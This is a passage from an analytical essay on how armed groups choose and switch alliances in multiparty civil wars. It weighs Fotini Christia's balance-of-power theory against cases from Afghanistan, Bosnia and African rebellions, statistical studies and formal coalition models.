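Christia replies that every theory has to take something as given, and that the omission would damage her findings only if some missing factor both created a group and shaped its later alliances. Staniland, she says, names no such factor. Omar's religious authority could plausibly be one. It helped to build the movement, and it may have made it easier for a Pashtun commander to justify surrendering to the Taliban than to Massoud. If so, some of the switching that looks like a response to the Taliban's strength was a response to the kind of group they were.

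#### Why Massoud did not join

By the end of 1998 Massoud and his allies held only the Panjshir Valley, north of Kabul, and the north-eastern provinces of Takhar and Badakhshan. Staniland considers Massoud's refusal to join the Taliban a problem for the theory that armed groups seek only power, because a leader with that aim would have made terms with the side that was about to win.

Christia's condition about credible guarantees offers an explanation for why Massoud did not join the Taliban. They had killed Najibullah, the last communist president, when they took Kabul in 1996, and Mazari had died in their custody. Massoud was their most dangerous enemy and could expect no better. But Akbari had even less power to enforce a promise, and he joined them anyway and survived to sit in parliament after 2005. The theory needs to explain why the Taliban were an acceptable partner for Akbari but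 not for Massoud.

One possible reason is that a small faction leader is useful to a winner and poses no threat, while the head of a rival government remains dangerous even after he submits. On that view, the weakest groups should join first and the strongest of the losers should hold out longest. Massoud was also better able to resist. E-International Relations describes him as the Afghan commander most adept at creating political structures, and his remaining territory was hard to attack. Conviction may also have played a part, though a man with no safe way to surrender would have acted much the same without it.

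Suicide bombers killed Ahmad Shah Massoud two days before the attacks of 11 September 2001. After the attacks, the United States fought alongside his Northern Alliance and, as Sinno (2015) describes, reversed the Taliban's gains. Nobody choosing sides in 1998 could have counted on American intervention, and most of the commanders who joined the Taliban had made what then looked like the safer choice.

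## Bosnia, 1992 to 1995, and the war of 1941 to 1945

Bosnia's war is easier to follow than Afghanistan's because it had three main groups and only two nationwide changes of alliance. In the 1991 census, taken the year before Bosnia left Yugoslavia, 44 percent of its people were Muslim, 31 percent Serb and 17 percent Croat. The Muslims, now usually called Bosniaks, dominated the government's army. The Croats had their own army, backed by Croatia, and the Serbs had another, backed by Serbia.

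Religion is the main difference between Bosnia's Serbs, Croats and Muslims. Most Serbs are Orthodox and most Croats are Catholic, so their shared Christianity would suggest a Serb-Croat alliance against the Muslims. In *The Bosnian Civil War, 1992–1995*, Christia (2012) chose Bosnia partly because identity should decide alliances there if it does so anywhere. During nine months of fieldwork she interviewed political and military leaders and convicted war criminals. She also collected wartime alliance agreements and data on casualties and territory.

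### The three alignments

| Period | Main alignment | Relative power |
|---|---|---|
| From April 1992 | Muslims and Croats against Serbs | The Serbs had most of the heavy weapons and soon held about 70 percent of the country |
| 1993 to February 1994 | Muslims against Croats, with the Serbs helping one or the other in some places | The Serbs still held about 70 percent; the government had about 120,000 active troops but few heavy weapons |
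| From March 1994 | Muslims and Croats against Serbs | The Serbs held about 70 percent at first, and the peace settlement of 1995 left them 49 percent |

Christia's theory predicts the Muslim-Croat alliance of 1992. The Yugoslav army withdrew that May and left most of its arsenal to the Bosnian Serbs, so the two weaker groups combined against them. But Muslims and Croats also shared a political aim, which was to defend the result of the independence referendum. Most Serbs had boycotted it, and 99.4 percent of those who voted were in favour. Since a shared fear of the Serbs and a shared political aim both predict the alliance, it does little to show which explanation is right.

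During 1993 the Croats and Muslims, who had been allies, went to war with each other. Both remained enemies of the Serbs, but local commanders made their own arrangements. Serb forces helped the Croats against the government's army at Žepče, in central Bosnia, and helped the Muslims against the Croats around Mostar, in Herzegovina. Staniland, in McAllister and colleagues, regards the Serbs' help to the Muslims as temporary and opportunistic, because it committed neither side to anything and did not change what either could demand in a settlement.

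Estimates of the balance of power in 1993 depend on what one counts. Barber (1993), in *Muslim numbers make up for forces' lack of weapons*, cites the military specialist James Gow, who put the government's army at 120,000 active troops and 80,000 reservists. Both its enemies had far better weapons, but it had more men. In its July estimate, *Combatant Forces in the Former Yugoslavia* (1993), the CIA was more pessimistic about the government's chances. It judged that the Serbs could capture every remaining Muslim-held area, though they preferred to avoid the losses this would involve, and that the Croats could take more land from the government if Croatia's army helped them. It also judged that the government's army could not withstand a determined offensive and would slowly deteriorate without substantial outside support.

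Muslims and Croats agreed to a ceasefire in February 1994. In March their leaders signed an agreement in Washington that joined their territories in a federation.

### Why the two weaker sides fought each other

Pischedda, in McAllister and colleagues, considers the war between Muslims and Croats an anomaly for Christia's theory. It is as if B and C in the imaginary war had attacked each other while A held most of the country. The Serbs were even stronger in 1993 than at the start of the war, so the Muslims and Croats had more reason to be allied than when they first joined forces.

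Christia answers that regional balances of power had become decisive by then. In some areas where Serbs were a minority, their forces withdrew and left Muslims and Croats to divide power. Pischedda accepts that if eastern Bosnia, central Bosnia and Herzegovina are treated as separate wars, the groups in each balanced much as the theory predicts. The local deals fit this pattern, since the Serbs helped the Croats in central Bosnia, where the government's army was stronger than the Croats, and helped the Muslims in Herzegovina, where the Croats were stronger.

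The region around Bihać, in the north-west, also fits. Serb forces surrounded it and remained the nearest danger, and Drekovic notes in a master's thesis on the war that Muslims and Croats there stayed on the same side throughout.

Christia applied this analysis to individual municipalities, as she did to commanders in Afghanistan, recording where fighting broke out and which group held each place. But the effects of local power and local identity are hard to separate. A municipality with many Croats gave the Croat army more recruits, but Croat nationalists also wanted it for their own state. *Violence and the Changing Ethnic Map*, a study of settlement patterns and conflict in Bosnia, argues that violence was concentrated where groups' territorial claims clashed. Fighting between Muslims and Croats in mixed municipalities is consistent with either explanation.

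International peace plans gave Muslims and Croats a further reason to fight over such places. The Vance-Owen plan of January 1993 would have divided Bosnia into ten provinces, partly along ethnic lines. A later plan offered the Serbs 53 percent of the country, the government 30 percent and the Croats 17 percent. If the mediators were going to leave the Serbs with more than half of Bosnia, Muslims and Croats could most easily enlarge their shares at each other's expense. In this explanation, the two groups fought over spoils rather than out of fear, and neither had to believe it could win the whole war.

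#### When should groups look at the region instead of the country?

Pischedda objects that Christia does not say when the regional balance should replace the national one, and the objection is strongest here. One can explain both the alliance and its collapse by using the national balance for 1992 and regional balances for 1993, but only after the event. Christia agrees that the question needs more research, and her only guidance is that regional balances matter when groups are weak.

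Weakness cannot be the whole explanation, because Muslims and Croats were already weak in 1992. The Serbs had just acquired most of the Yugoslav army's weapons and were taking one town after another. By Christia's rule, regional rivalries should have mattered at least as much then as a year later, yet the two groups formed a national alliance.

A more plausible difference is that the Serbs had taken most of the land they wanted by 1993. They could still have captured more, but American intelligence doubted that they thought it worth the effort. A Muslim commander in central Bosnia might then have had less to fear from a powerful Serb army that was standing still than from a weaker Croat force trying to take his town. The political scientist Stephen Walt similarly argues that states form alliances in response to threats rather than to power alone. This distinction would explain when a group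 turns to its regional rival, but it would also change Christia's theory, because predicting alliances would require knowing what the strongest side intended to do with its power as well as how power was distributed.

#### Croatia's part in the break

Drekovic objects that Christia counts only domestic groups as parties to a civil war, which leaves out the governments directing some of them. By the end of 1993, Serbia's government was paying more than 1,800 officers of the Bosnian Serb army. Croatia's president, Franjo Tuđman, wanted to annex parts of Bosnia. He had Mate Boban replace Stjepan Kljuić as leader of the Bosnian Croats, and Boban then rejected the authority of the government in Sarajevo. Tuđman told his defence minister and his senior general that Croatia's future borders were being decided in Herzeg-Bosnia, the state Boban had proclaimed.

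Sefer Halilović, who commanded the government's army, said in early 1993 that without this influence he could settle his disputes with the Croats within minutes. He had an obvious reason to blame an outsider, and the two armies had serious political disagreements. But it is hard to describe the change of leadership as a decision by the Bosnian Croats about whom to fear. In Christia's theory, Croatia's troops and weapons can count toward the Bosnian Croats' relative power. Croatia's territorial ambitions are harder to fit into the theory, because they gave the Bosnian Croats a goal other than winning power in Bosnia.

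### American pressure and the alliance of 1994

Pischedda attributes the renewed alliance to intense American pressure, and the timing supports him. The Serbs had been the strongest group from the beginning, so their strength cannot explain why Muslims and Croats made peace in early 1994 rather than the previous summer.

Outsiders could put pressure on the Bosnian Croats through Croatia, whose army they needed to hold the territory they had taken. In February 1994 the United Nations Security Council threatened Croatia with serious measures if it did not withdraw its troops from Bosnia. Croatia also wanted Western support in its dispute with the Serbs who had seized part of its territory.

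The Croats also had military reasons to stop fighting, since they had been losing ground in central Bosnia. That could explain why they wanted a new arrangement, but not why they chose the Muslims as partners. A formal alliance with the Serbs was the obvious alternative, and some local Croat commanders already had one in practice. Tuđman does not seem to have given up the idea. Drekovic reports that Tuđman's adviser Ivić Pašalić went to Banja Luka in 1994, after the Washington agreement, to discuss the partition of Bosnia with the Serb leader Radovan Karadžić. Croatia had changed its conduct but not its aims, as one would expect if the pressure was decisive.

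The agreement quickly shifted the balance of power toward the government. According to the CIA memo *Government Forces Seizing Initiative* (May 1994), the agreement freed as many as 25,000 to 35,000 government troops who had been fighting the Croats. These were about a quarter of the government's troops, which implies a total of 100,000 to 140,000, close to Gow's estimate. Deliveries to the government through Croatia also resumed. But the CIA judged the government almost certainly unable to reverse most of the Serbs' gains.

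By June 1995 the Serbs' position had weakened. The CIA (1995) reported that their overwhelming advantage in heavy weapons had slowly declined, that they had probably used up their reserves of men, and that Belgrade had reduced its support. The Bosnian government had captured about 100 square kilometres around Bihać that spring, although a costly attack near Tuzla had failed. That summer and autumn, Croatian and Bosnian government offensives, together with NATO air strikes, took much of western Bosnia from the Serbs. The Dayton peace agreement gave the Muslim-Croat federation 51 percent of the country.

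The alliance held until the war ended, although on the size principle alone it should have come under strain as it began to win. The Serbs were losing strength, and the weaker partner had more reason to worry about what the other would do after victory. Christia's theory allows for an alliance to last in these conditions if an outside power can protect the weaker partner, and the United States could punish whichever side broke the agreement. After Dayton, NATO sent about 60,000 troops to enforce the peace. The third alignment therefore supports her argument about commitment problems better than it supports the claim that groups look for the smallest coalition that can win.

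### Abdić's breakaway around Bihać

Some Muslims also fought one another. Fikret Abdić ran Agrokomerc, a food company that employed 13,000 people in the north-west, one of Bosnia's poorest areas before he built it up. People there called him "babo", or father, and a corruption case that kept him in detention for two years hardly damaged his popularity. In the 1990 elections he won about 200,000 more votes than Alija Izetbegović, but his party did not support him for the presidency, so Izetbegović took the post.

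The war cut the region off from Sarajevo, 330 kilometres away. Abdić told its people that neither the United Nations nor the 5th Corps, the government's force in Bihać, could protect them, and that Izetbegović was prolonging the war. On 27 September 1993 he proclaimed the Autonomous Province of Western Bosnia, with its capital at Velika Kladuša. He made peace with Boban in October and cooperated with the Serbs, while his followers fought the 5th Corps.

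Abdić's faction split off to form its own group, then allied with its old group's enemies. He claimed overwhelming support but had collected only 17,238 signatures in a region of about 150,000 people. Drekovic finds that most of Abdić's supporters were connected with Agrokomerc. Soldiers from the area could also expect higher pay from him than from Sarajevo.

Christia's book attributes splits to uneven battlefield losses. One could argue that the siege put people around Bihać in greater danger than Muslims elsewhere, but the 5th Corps and its supporters there were under the same siege and stayed loyal. *Following the Money* (2008), an earlier article by Christia about this conflict, gives more weight to local economic rewards. It argues that a charismatic local leader can divide an ethnic group if he can guarantee his people's survival and pay them. This is close to Seymour's explanation,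 and it better explains why the division ran between people who depended on Abdić's company and people who did not.

Abdić could not use ethnicity to justify fighting other Muslims, so he said he was defending Western democracy against Izetbegović's plan for an Islamic state. Christia would expect a leader with new allies to offer a new justification like this. His justification did not persuade most Muslims in the region, and some Bosnian Serbs who had stayed in Bihać served in the 5th Corps.

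Abdić, like Karuna in Sri Lanka, could not last without a patron. The 5th Corps drove him out in August 1994. He returned with Serb help at the end of the year, but his province collapsed in August 1995, within days of Croatia's army overrunning the Serb-held territory next to it.

### The war of 1941 to 1945

Christia (2012), in *The Bosnian Civil War, 1941–1945*, shows how politicians in the 1990s often described their enemies in terms from the earlier war, casting the Serbs as royalist Chetniks and the Croats as fascist Ustasha. After Germany and Italy invaded Yugoslavia in 1941, the Ustasha ruled a Croatian state that included Bosnia, and they massacred Serbs there. Christia uses the 1941–1945 war to test whether her theory still holds where ideology was an important division.

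Several alliances did change with the balance of power. The Chetniks and the communist Partisans began their uprising in Serbia together, and MDWiki's *Partisan–Chetnik War (1941–1945)* attributes the uprising's early success to their cooperation. After the two groups became rivals, some Chetnik commanders in Bosnia made agreements with the Ustasha state against the Partisans in 1942, despite the massacres. Hoare's *Muslim autonomism and the Partisan movement* describes conservative Muslims who wanted self-rule for Bosnia and sought help against the Ustasha from Germans, Italians, Partisans or even the Chetniks, who were trying to exterminate Muslims.

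These examples fit Christia's argument well, but those who switched sides later often joined the stronger party. Dobroslav Jevđević, a Chetnik leader whom she quotes, said that "the masses are fluid and are joining the stronger party". In 1944, as Germany was losing the war, many Chetniks and soldiers from the Croatian state's regular army accepted an amnesty and joined the Partisans. Ilic (2012) goes further than Christia and argues that the warring parties' strategic needs shaped the ethnic and ideological divisions themselves.

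The Partisans, however, never allied with the Ustasha. Many of their fighters in Bosnia were Serbs who had fled Ustasha massacres, and an alliance would probably have driven them away. A general refusal to deal with fascists doesn't explain the Partisans' choice, since they negotiated with the Germans in March 1943 over prisoners and a possible truce. Christia could say that avoiding the alliance protected the Partisans' relative power, but that power depended on which allies their fighters would accept, and in her theory leaders can justify any ally to their followers.

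## Statistical tests across many wars

Christia built her theory on the wars in Afghanistan and Bosnia, where no group could easily defeat all the others. Tests on more wars can show whether the same patterns hold elsewhere. For these tests, researchers need a number for each group's strength and a rule for deciding which groups are allied, and these choices can affect the result.

### Christia's fifty-three wars

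In her own test, Christia measures how often the groups in a war changed allies, which she calls alliance portfolio volatility. She compares this volatility across types of war and then uses regression, a method that estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding others constant. One factor she examines is whether the distribution of power was hegemonic, meaning one party was far stronger than the rest. The other is whether the war's main division was ascriptive, meaning it followed ethnicity, religion or another trait people are usually born into.

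Christia replies to her critics in McAllister and colleagues that the book's data support her prediction that alliances change less often in hegemonic wars. She concludes in *Quantitative Testing on the Universe of Cases of Multiparty Civil Wars* that relative power explains the variation in alliance choices and that shared identity does not sufficiently explain it.

Shifting alliances may help to cause an even balance of power as well as result from one. Christia herself argues that years of shifting alliances kept any one Afghan group from becoming dominant, and the same may also have happened in other wars. A comparison that gives each war a single classification cannot separate the two effects.

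State weakness is another possible explanation. The dominant party in a hegemonic war is usually a government, so evenly balanced wars will tend to occur in weak states, where Seymour also expects more switching.

The result about identity is limited because it depends on whether a war as a whole is mainly ethnic, which does not show whether two particular groups are alike. Alliances could change often in a war even if every group chose partners similar to itself. Gade and colleagues compared pairs of groups in Syria, and Balcells and colleagues did so across many wars. Both studies found that ideology affects who works with whom.

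With only fifty-three wars, a few cases can also change the estimate. Mampilly's complaint that Christia left out Sudan's north-south war therefore matters more here than for the average rates. If she had classified Khartoum as far stronger than the southern rebels, the war would have counted against her prediction, as a hegemonic war with unusually frequent changes of alliance. If she had classified the two sides as closely matched, it would have supported her prediction.

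### African rebels who fought the same government

*Who Joins and Who Fights?*, a draft by Martin Steinwand and Nils Metternich dated January 2017, examines which coalitions form rather than how often alliances change. Formal alliances between rebels are rare. Steinwand and Metternich could identify only four in Africa between 1989 and 2010, so they looked for what they call tacit coalitions. Rebel groups count as a tacit coalition in any month when they fight the same government without fighting each other. The measure leaves out coalitions between rebels and the government, so it shows which rebels fight at the same time rather than who switches sides.

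The data come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's records of violent events in Africa. They begin in 1989, and the draft gives the final year as 2010 in some places and 2014 in others. For each country and year, Steinwand and Metternich listed every coalition that the active rebel groups could have formed. Three groups, for example, could form three pairs or one alliance of all three. This gave 120 potential coalitions and 201 yearly observations. For each observation, they counted the months, from 0 to 12, in which the coalition was active. Coalitions were active for an average of just under two months per observation, and 65 of the 120 potential coalitions never formed.

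They measured a group's strength by the area in which it fought, drawing a boundary around all its recorded clashes in a year. They then measured inequality between the areas of a coalition's members with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all the areas are equal and cannot exceed 0.5 for a pair of groups. A drop from 0.5 to 0 added more than two and a half months a year to the time a coalition was active.

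The draft also allows some smaller comparisons, based on coefficients from the model that accounts for how long the coalition was active in the previous year.

| Change in the coalition | Estimated effect on the months it is active |
|---|---|
| A pair's areas go from a 75–25 split to an equal split | 65% more |
| The members' combined area goes from 10 to 50 percent of the country | 36% more |
| It has one more member, with everything else the same | 43% fewer |

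Part of the effect of balance may come from how the measures work. A group with few recorded clashes will usually have a small area. If all its clashes fall in two months, it can count as another group's ally for at most two months that year. A pair with very unequal areas will therefore tend to have a low count even if the two groups are close allies. The count can also be too high, because two groups at opposite ends of a country may happen to attack the government in the same month without any contact.

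Steinwand and Metternich checked the measure against known relationships in Sudan and Uganda. In Sudan, the two groups that most often fought the government in the same month were the National Democratic Alliance and the SPLA, which were allies. In Uganda, they were the Allied Democratic Forces and the Lord's Resistance Army, which reportedly cooperated. But Sudan supported both Ugandan groups, so a common patron might explain their cooperation better than similar strength. Popovic, in *Inter-Rebel Alliances in the Shadow of Foreign Sponsors*, notes that research on rebel alliances has concentrated on internal factors such as the balance of power, and argues that foreign sponsors encourage alliances, especially between groups that share a sponsor. In Syria, however, Gade and colleagues found that sharing a sponsor made no difference.

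A second test in the draft uses 210 yearly observations of individual groups instead of coalitions. Rebels spent about three and a half fewer months a year in tacit coalitions when one group had nearly all the rebel strength in a country than when strength was as concentrated as it would be between two equal groups. Groups with about half of the total rebel area spent about five more months in coalitions than the very largest and very smallest groups. This may be because very strong groups don't need partners and very weak ones have too little to offer.

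### What changed in the published version

Steinwand and Metternich's 2017 draft reports that coalitions form more often when their joint capability is higher. Their 2020 version instead reports that coalitions are more likely if their joint capability is "not too high", as does the published version, *Who Joins and Who Fights?* (2022). All three versions report that balanced coalitions form more often.

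The later result about joint strength fits the size principle better, because a group that wants a large share of the spoils should avoid a coalition much stronger than it needs. But the reversal suggests that the effect of joint strength depends heavily on how researchers measure or model it, which is a reason to trust the finding about balance more.

The published article also reports evidence that geography and ethnic ties help groups achieve more together than their separate strengths would suggest. For instance, groups in different places can force a government to fight on two fronts. In the draft, the evidence for distance weakened in the stricter models. Ethnic ties had no clear effect on whether a particular coalition formed, although groups in countries where some rebels shared an ethnic base spent more time in coalitions.

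In their draft, Steinwand and Metternich use Syria to illustrate why balance matters. In December 2012 the Free Syrian Army's units united under a Supreme Military Council, and the Syrian Islamic Liberation Front, an alliance of up to 20 Islamist groups, aligned itself with them. A year later most of the Front's members joined a new Islamic Front, which stopped cooperating with the Council. Steinwand and Metternich attribute the break to the Islamists' growing strength relative to the Free Syrian Army.

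The partner that left was growing stronger, whereas Christia expects the weaker partner to leave. This makes fear an unlikely motive. The group may no longer have wanted to share the gains with a declining ally. It also left a mostly secular force to join other Islamists, so shared ideology could explain the move too.

### Switching between the government and the rebels

In *The Grass Is Always Greener?*, Sabine Otto measured side-switching more directly. Her History of Armed Actors Dataset records when and where groups moved between the government's side and its opponents' side. She used it to test her predictions about weak states and crowded alliances.

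Otto also considered whether a group was able to switch. A leader has to persuade the members to move together. Otto expected this to be easier in groups that had formed through an earlier split, because their members would be more alike and the groups more cohesive. She found that both a group's incentives and its ability to switch affect whether it does.

The result about incentives could support either of the main explanations based on power or gain. When many groups are on the same side, each may expect a smaller share of the spoils, as the size principle suggests. They may also compete for the same towns and patron, as Seymour would expect. The number of groups is a poor measure of whether their coalition is too large, since ten small militias may add less strength than one large one.

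The effect of earlier splits might have a different cause from the one Otto proposes. Karuna's faction in Sri Lanka was a splinter group that accepted government help, but it was hardly cohesive. Its switch fits Staniland's "fratricidal flipping" better, because the faction needed protection from the movement it had left.

### Weak rebels who fight each other

The logic of balancing suggests that two rebel groups that are both much weaker than the government should cooperate, or at least leave each other alone. Pischedda, in McAllister and colleagues, lists several wars in which such groups did neither.

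| War | Fighting among the rebels |
|---|---|
| Algeria, against France | The National Liberation Front destroyed the rival Algerian National Movement, with most of the fighting in 1955–1957 |
| Angola, against Portugal | The National Front for the Liberation of Angola and the Popular Movement for the Liberation of Angola fought from the beginning of the rebellion |
| Eritrea, against Ethiopia | The Eritrean Liberation Front and the Eritrean People's Liberation Front clashed in 1975 and 1980 |
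| Iraqi Kurdistan, against Baghdad | The Kurdistan Democratic Party and the Patriotic Union of Kurdistan fought in the late 1970s and early 1980s |
| Sri Lanka | The Tamil Tigers destroyed most of their Tamil rivals in 1986 |
| Kashmir, against India | Pro-Pakistan groups attacked the Jammu and Kashmir Liberation Front, which wanted independence |

Pischedda suggests that rebel groups often want to dominate their own camp before they defeat the government. A larger movement may fight more efficiently, has fewer rivals that could later betray it, and has to share less if it wins. Attacking a rival makes most sense when the fight will be short and the government cannot take advantage of it, for military or political reasons. On this account, a weak group can become strong enough to threaten the state by absorbing its rivals.

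Christia replies that her theory is probabilistic, so individual exceptions do not refute it. She considers the relevant test to be whether switching is less common in hegemonic wars. Pischedda concedes that he did not select his cases at random. A list of famous examples cannot show how often weak rebels fight each other, because it leaves out wars in which they cooperated or stayed apart.

But her reply is about switching, and most of his examples are about rebels who attacked each other while both were still fighting the government. Rebels could often fight each other in these wars even if alliances rarely changed. Answering him would require comparing how often rebels fought each other with how often they cooperated, across all wars with a dominant government. The theory would also need to specify roughly how many exceptions it allows, because otherwise almost any list of exceptions would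 be compatible with a probabilistic theory.

Staniland raises a related problem about long insurgencies in Burma, north-eastern India and the southern Philippines. The rebels there have little prospect of outright victory, so the search for a winning coalition does not explain why they ally or fight as they do.

### Whether power matters, and whether groups want the smallest winning coalition

Christia's result and that of Steinwand and Metternich are both evidence that relative power affects alliances, but neither shows that groups seek the smallest coalition that can win. To show this, a researcher would have to know how strong each possible coalition was and how much strength it needed to win.

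Small errors in measuring strength can reverse the theory's prediction. In the earlier example, A has 45 percent of the fighting strength, B 30 and C 25, so B and C can form a winning coalition. If an observer has underestimated A by six points, A has 51 percent and can win alone. The theory then predicts that the others will join A instead of combining against it. Few estimates of troops or territory in a civil war are accurate to within six points.

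Guerrilla wars make the problem worse. Pischedda points out that rebels usually begin as small bands and hope to gain strength while the government loses the will to fight. Algeria's rebels won although the French army was still far stronger, so by troop numbers they were never a winning coalition. An observer can usually tell only after the war whether such rebels were a potential winning coalition from the start. Christia's territorial data still give a reasonable idea of which alliance was stronger, which is enough to test whether groups tend to balance.

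The size principle makes the more specific prediction that coalitions too weak to win will seldom form, those just strong enough will form most often, and much stronger ones will also be rare. Steinwand and Metternich's published finding about joint strength fits the last part of this prediction. Evidence that coalitions are most common at about the strength needed to defeat the government would support the principle much more strongly, but a group's area of activity is a poor guide to how much strength that takes.

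The finding about balanced partners doesn't settle the matter either, because two groups with 10 percent of the strength each are perfectly balanced but still cannot win together. The penalty for an extra member in the 2017 draft has a similar limitation, since a coalition of two groups can be far stronger than a coalition of four. Steinwand and Metternich themselves think larger coalitions are rarer because cooperation is harder among more groups.

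By the draft's estimates, the preference for equal partners may have little effect on which groups become partners. Suppose A, B and C are rebel groups active in 45, 30 and 25 percent of a country. B and C are closer in area, but A and B have the larger combined area. The two effects almost cancel out, so A and B would spend about 4 percent more months together than B and C. That difference is far too small to detect with 201 observations.

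Balanced coalitions are better evidence that groups fear a stronger partner, because an equal ally is less of a threat whether or not the coalition is the smallest that could win. Steinwand and Metternich interpret the same finding as a sign that groups worry about how allies will divide the spoils, and perhaps about fighting over them after victory.

*In the Shadow of Rivalry*, a dissertation on rebel alliances from 1944 to 2001, offers some evidence that alliances marked by rivalry and competition were more likely to lead to a rebel victory, but also made it more likely that war would return. The risk of renewed war was higher no matter how the first war had ended, so quarrels among victorious allies cannot be the only reason.

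## When one side is strong enough to win alone

Balancing is most attractive when the weaker groups can win together. In the earlier war, A had 45 percent of the fighting strength, B had 30 and C had 25, so B and C could beat A. Suppose instead that A has 60 percent, B has 25 and C has 15. A is now dominant because it is stronger than B and C combined. B and C can resist with poor odds, or join A and hope it treats them well.

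### Joining the stronger side for gain or safety

Stephen Walt defined bandwagoning as siding with the source of the danger, which amounts to giving in, and he found that threatened states seldom do it. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, objects that Walt studied only states that faced a serious external threat, which leaves out a state that joins a conqueror to gain part of a neighbour's land. In Schweller's view, states balance to avoid losses and usually bandwagon to make gains, so a state may join the stronger side even when nobody threatens it.

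Schweller compares how much a state would sacrifice to gain something new with how much it would sacrifice to keep what it has. A strong, satisfied state will resist a conqueror, while a state with limited aims that wants more will follow one in the hope of a share. Schweller calls this kind of follower a jackal, after the animal that eats what the lion leaves.

Hungary behaved this way before the Second World War. After the Munich agreement of 1938, Germany and Italy pressed Czechoslovakia to give Hungary a strip of southern Slovakia and part of Ruthenia, and in March 1939 Hitler let Hungary take the rest of Ruthenia. Hungary joined the Anti-Comintern Pact that February and left the League of Nations in April. Such gains can also serve a defensive purpose, because a stronger follower is better able to resist the conqueror later.

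Some states join the stronger side mainly to be safe. If war is coming and neither side is especially threatening, a state may want to avoid being on the losing side. Others join once the outcome is clear, because they want a share of the spoils or expect punishment for staying out. Turkey declared war on Germany and Japan in February 1945, after the Allies had decided to invite only countries that had entered the war by 1 March to the founding conference of the United Nations.

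Those who join the stronger side may not get the reward they expected. Italy abandoned its partners in 1915 to take territory from Austria, but Schweller judges that the Allies gave it a loser's share at Versailles. Spain and France agreed in 1500 to seize Naples from its king, then quarrelled over it and fought each other in Italy, on and off, for nearly sixty years.

Napoleon rewarded some followers and mistreated others. After beating Russia at Friedland in 1807, he offered the tsar an alliance and new territory, and Russia did not turn against him when he fought Austria two years later. Prussia's foreign minister had hoped to join the same alliance, but Napoleon took a third of Prussia's land. By February 1814, the coalition that defeated France had twice its forces. Schweller argues that this coalition would never have formed if Napoleon had not attacked his own allies and neutral states.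 On this account, Napoleon lost his dominance because he mistreated his followers, and his enemies could not have defeated him by themselves.

Schweller chose these cases to illustrate an argument, so they cannot show how common bandwagoning is. Some broader evidence comes from a working paper in which Ruggiero estimated a model of which countries join wars between states and found that countries do bandwagon. But civil wars favour Walt's argument more than wars between states do, because most armed groups do face a threat to their existence. Hungary could expect to remain a state with its own army after a German victory, but a victorious government can disband a militia and imprison its commander.

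Niou and Zeigler's *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation* offers a way to combine the two views. In their model, three players divide their resources between production and fighting. Two may ally against the third and, if they win, share what it has left in proportion to their military efforts. When Niou and Zeigler add the risk that the allies will fall out, they find it is generally better to bandwagon with friends but balance with enemies. Christia's condition about a credible guarantee has a similar effect, since a group with such a guarantee has less reason to treat a strong ally as a future enemy.

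Distrust also does harm before anyone breaks a promise. Niou and Zeigler find that when an alliance is unstable, the weaker ally has to put a larger proportion of its resources into fighting than the stronger one does. A weak group that joins a powerful side it does not trust may therefore have to devote much of its resources to staying armed.

### Christia's exception for a dominant side

Christia expects groups to change sides less often when one side is dominant, and to join that side once it seems likely to win outright. Staniland, summarising her book in McAllister and colleagues, adds that foreign intervention can end the realignments if it settles the balance of power.

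The idea of a minimum winning coalition helps explain this exception. A has 60 percent of the strength, so it forms such a coalition by itself. If B joins A, their coalition is larger than necessary, because A could still win without B. B and C have only 40 percent between them, so they cannot win without A.

Under the size principle, A should therefore keep the others out, and B and C cannot form a winning coalition without A. This explains why a small shift in power no longer causes a change of alliance, but not why B and C would end up on A's side. Greed gives them a reason to join A, but also gives A a reason to refuse them. Christia expects groups to accommodate the likely winner, which assumes that the winner will accept them.

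The Taliban evidently wanted the commanders who joined them on the way to Kabul. A dominant side may accept recruits because they shorten the war, hold districts its own troops do not know, or might help the enemy if turned away. The size principle leaves out the first two reasons because it does not account for the time and resources needed to win.

Pischedda describes rebels who fought each other while a stronger government was fighting them both. These cases contradict the idea that weak groups balance against the strongest. They are less of a problem for the size principle, under which the weaker groups, B and C, have no particular reason to cooperate if they would lose even together.

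Christia's exception for bandwagoning also requires that people expect one side to win outright, and superior numbers do not always create that expectation. In the long insurgencies in Burma and the southern Philippines, the government was much stronger than the rebels, but they could reasonably doubt that it was about to win.

### When a strong government accepts rebel allies

Steinwand and Metternich, whose African data the previous section discussed, also built a model in their 2017 draft that helps explain when a strong side would want partners. The players are a government and three rebel groups. All four propose a coalition at the same time, and a coalition forms only if every member proposed it. Otherwise, they fight separately. Steinwand and Metternich looked for equilibria, outcomes in which no player could do better by changing its own choice while the others kept theirs.

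A coalition's fighting strength is its members' combined strength raised to a power, α. Its chance of winning is its fighting strength divided by the total fighting strength of all sides, as in Polborn and Polborn's formula for battles. If α is above 1, groups achieve more together than apart, and Steinwand and Metternich call these gains synergies.

The result also depends on how allies share the spoils. Steinwand and Metternich assume that allies who cannot make binding agreements will fight over the spoils after winning, so each can expect a share in proportion to its strength. This gives the same division as Gamson's rule, but for a different reason. Their alternative is a binding agreement to share equally.

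With proportional sharing and four equally strong players, all 15 possible arrangements are equilibria when α is 1.3, including one coalition of all four. Fewer arrangements are equilibria when power is less equal. Suppose the government has 40 percent of the strength and three rebel groups have 36, 12 and 12. In some equilibria, the government allies with the largest rebel group. Under the formula, if everyone fights separately, the government's expected share of the spoils is 43.7 percent and the largest rebel group's is 38.1 percent. If those two ally, their expected shares rise to 44.5 and 40.1 percent, at the expense of the smaller groups.

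If the government has more than half the total strength and every pair of groups has equal synergies, the government fights alone in every equilibrium. The model does not predict whether the three rebel groups will unite, because there are equilibria in which they all fight separately, any two ally, or all three ally. Apart from the case of four equal players, the draft's examples give the government either 40 or 60 percent of the total strength, so the results are less informative about governments close to the 50 percent threshold.

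Steinwand and Metternich conclude that coalitions are more likely to break up as power becomes more concentrated. Christia, by contrast, expects fewer changes of alliance when one side is dominant. They could both be right if alliances break up while one side is becoming dominant, leaving few to change once it is dominant.

An exception arises when some groups work together better than others. In another simulation, the government has 60 percent of total strength and three rebel groups have 15, 15 and 10, but the government works particularly well with one of the larger rebel groups. Some equilibria now include an alliance between them. With strength measured in percentage points and α for that pair raised from 1.3 to 1.43, the government expects about 72 percent of the spoils with this ally, compared with 70 percent if all four fight separately. A militia that knows the terrain better than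 the regular army might be such a partner, so the exception may matter as much in practice as the rule.

### What each group can expect

The same formula shows what A, B and C would gain or lose from each possible alliance. Their strengths are 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, α is 1.3, and allies share the spoils in proportion to strength.

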